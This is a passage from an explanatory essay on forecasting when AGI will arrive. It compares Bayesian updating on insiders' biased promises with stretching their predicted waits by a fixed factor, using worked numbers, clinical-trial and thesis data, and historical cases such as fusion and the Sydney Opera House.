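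PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes how project planners can compare the predicted and actual costs of many finished projects to see where a new one is likely to fall. This works for roads or office buildings because there are plenty of them. It is harder to do for AGI because there are few comparable breakthroughs, and no agreement on which they are.

### The discount in numbers

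A generalist must choose a starting probability, but can then calculate how far an insider's statement should change it. Suppose insiders say a breakthrough will come "within five years" in 80 per cent of the cases where this is true and in 40 per cent of the cases where it is false. These invented rates describe a source that is often wrong.

Take 100 technologies, of which 10 will arrive within five years. Insiders will promise 8 of those 10, and also 36 of the other 90. The chance that a promised technology arrives is therefore:

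8 ÷ (8 + 36) ≈ 18%

If 30 of the 100 will arrive, insiders will promise 24 of them and 28 of the other 70:

24 ÷ (24 + 28) ≈ 46%

So a generalist with a prior of 10 per cent should move to 18 per cent, and one with a prior of 30 per cent to 46 per cent. If insiders make the promise equally often whether or not it comes true, neither should move.

| Insiders promise it when true | Insiders promise it when false | Prior of 10% becomes | Prior of 30% becomes |
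|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 80% | 60% | 13% | 36% |
| 80% | 40% | 18% | 46% |
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 63% |

With the lower prior and the original rates, 36 of the 44 promises fail. Insiders are then wrong about four times out of five, but a promise still nearly doubles the chance that the technology will arrive. Biased forecasters are informative unless they say the same thing regardless of the truth. To show that they do, one has to know what they said about technologies that did arrive, as well as count their failures.

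In the clinical trials, the same investigators were both kinds of source. Figures from Benjamin and colleagues imply that investigators had called a positive main result more likely than not in roughly 34 of the 45 trials that got one and 27 of the 59 that didn't (76 per cent against 46 per cent, close to the invented rates above). The figures also imply that they had called finishing on time more likely than not in roughly 60 of the 72 trials that did and 365 of the 464 that didn't (83 per cent against 79 per cent). Someone with a prior of 30 per cent should therefore move to about 41 per cent if an investigator is optimistic about results, but only to about 31 per cent if the investigator is optimistic about the schedule.

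The students' predictions were far more useful, even though most students finished later than they had predicted. Those who predicted longer times generally took longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times, so a supervisor could have used the predictions to estimate which students would finish first.

Enthusiasts' doubts can be more informative than their promises. If 10 of 100 proposed technologies are coming, and insiders promise 8 of those 10 and 36 of the other 90, then only 2 of the 56 they don't promise are coming. If they decline to promise a technology, its estimated probability should therefore fall from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent.

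Some sceptics in Rosenberg's study seem to have overlooked this. Nine sceptics answered a question about how their forecasts would change if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2030. Seven said their forecasts wouldn't change at all. They may have had good reasons to distrust these researchers' warnings. But a researcher who has warned about AI for years and then becomes much less worried is no longer repeating the same warning whatever the evidence.

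The table also shows that a generalist's prior can matter more than the discount, so two people could agree completely about how much laboratory leaders exaggerate and still disagree about AGI. With the original rates, starting at 30 per cent instead of 10 raises the final answer by 28 points. Treating insiders as uninformative, instead of using those rates, lowers it by only 8 points for a generalist who started at 10 per cent and 16 for one who started at 30. A generalist who starts at 10 per cent and finds insiders very informative, with rates of 80 and 20 per cent, ends up at 31 per cent, which is about where the other generalist started.

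Several leaders giving the same date is weaker evidence than it seems. If five insiders were independent and each had the original rates, their joint promise would raise a prior of 10 per cent to 78 per cent. But if all five are looking at the same trends and competing for the same investors, the probability could stay close to the 18 per cent that one of them would justify.

The main weakness of this method is that nobody knows the two rates for laboratory leaders, because too few of their longer-range claims have reached their predicted dates. The rates may differ between leaders. A generalist can also easily count the same evidence twice. If the generalist chose a prior of 30 per cent because of recent progress in AI, and insiders base their dates on that progress, the calculation gives the insiders' promise too much weight.

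### Stretching the date instead

Many people use a simpler discount and multiply the insider's predicted wait by a fixed number. Clinical researchers have a similar rule for patient numbers. *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* quotes Muench's Third Law, under which researchers divide the number of cases promised for a study by at least ten. For dates, the right factor has varied enormously. The table combines forecasts from the cases with examples from Buehler and colleagues.

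| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's transcontinental railway, 1871 | 10 years | 14 years | 1.4 |
| Students' theses | 34 days | 56 days | 1.6 |
| AI writes 90% of merged code at Anthropic, 2025 | Up to 6 months | About 15–20 months | About 2.5–3 |
| Sydney Opera House, 1957 | About 6 years | 16 years | 2.7 |
| Laser ignition, 2004 | About 6 years | 18 years | 3 |
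| Musk's complete autonomy, 2015 | 2 years | At least 11 years | At least 5.5 |
| Fusion breakeven, 1975 | 3 years | 47 years | About 16 |

Stretching works best for familiar jobs that people nearly always finish, with similar delays each time. A supervisor with years of records could reasonably multiply students' estimates by 1.6. But the correction may fix the average without making individual forecasts more accurate. When the students gave pessimistic dates, their average lateness fell from 22 days to 7, but the typical error stayed at about 23 days because more of them finished well before their dates.

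The method has worse problems with breakthroughs. It assumes that the technology will arrive, so it gives a later date for assemblers even if Smalley was right that nobody can build one. It also fails when forecasters keep setting new dates. Tripling Musk's December 2015 estimate of two years would have put complete autonomy at the end of 2021. By then he had made new predictions, and tripling those waits would also have given wrong dates.

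Stretching the predicted wait also makes cautious forecasts worse. In 2025 OpenAI was fairly confident that AI would make significant discoveries in 2028. Tripling that wait gives 2034, eight years after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A probability calculation can allow for early arrival and for the chance that a technology never works, though its answer is only as reliable as the prior and the two rates.

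The two methods give very different pictures of the current disagreement about AGI. A laboratory leader who says 2028 is predicting a wait of about two years. Doubling or tripling that wait, which would have been about right for laser ignition and Anthropic's code, gives a date between 2030 and 2032. Reaching the superforecasters' median of 2047 would require multiplying it by about ten. Fusion breakeven shows that errors this large do happen, but multiplying by ten isn't a routine correction for optimism. Most of the gap must come from what superforecasters already believe about how hard AGI is to build, so a generalist who adopts their date needs to defend that belief as well as the discount.
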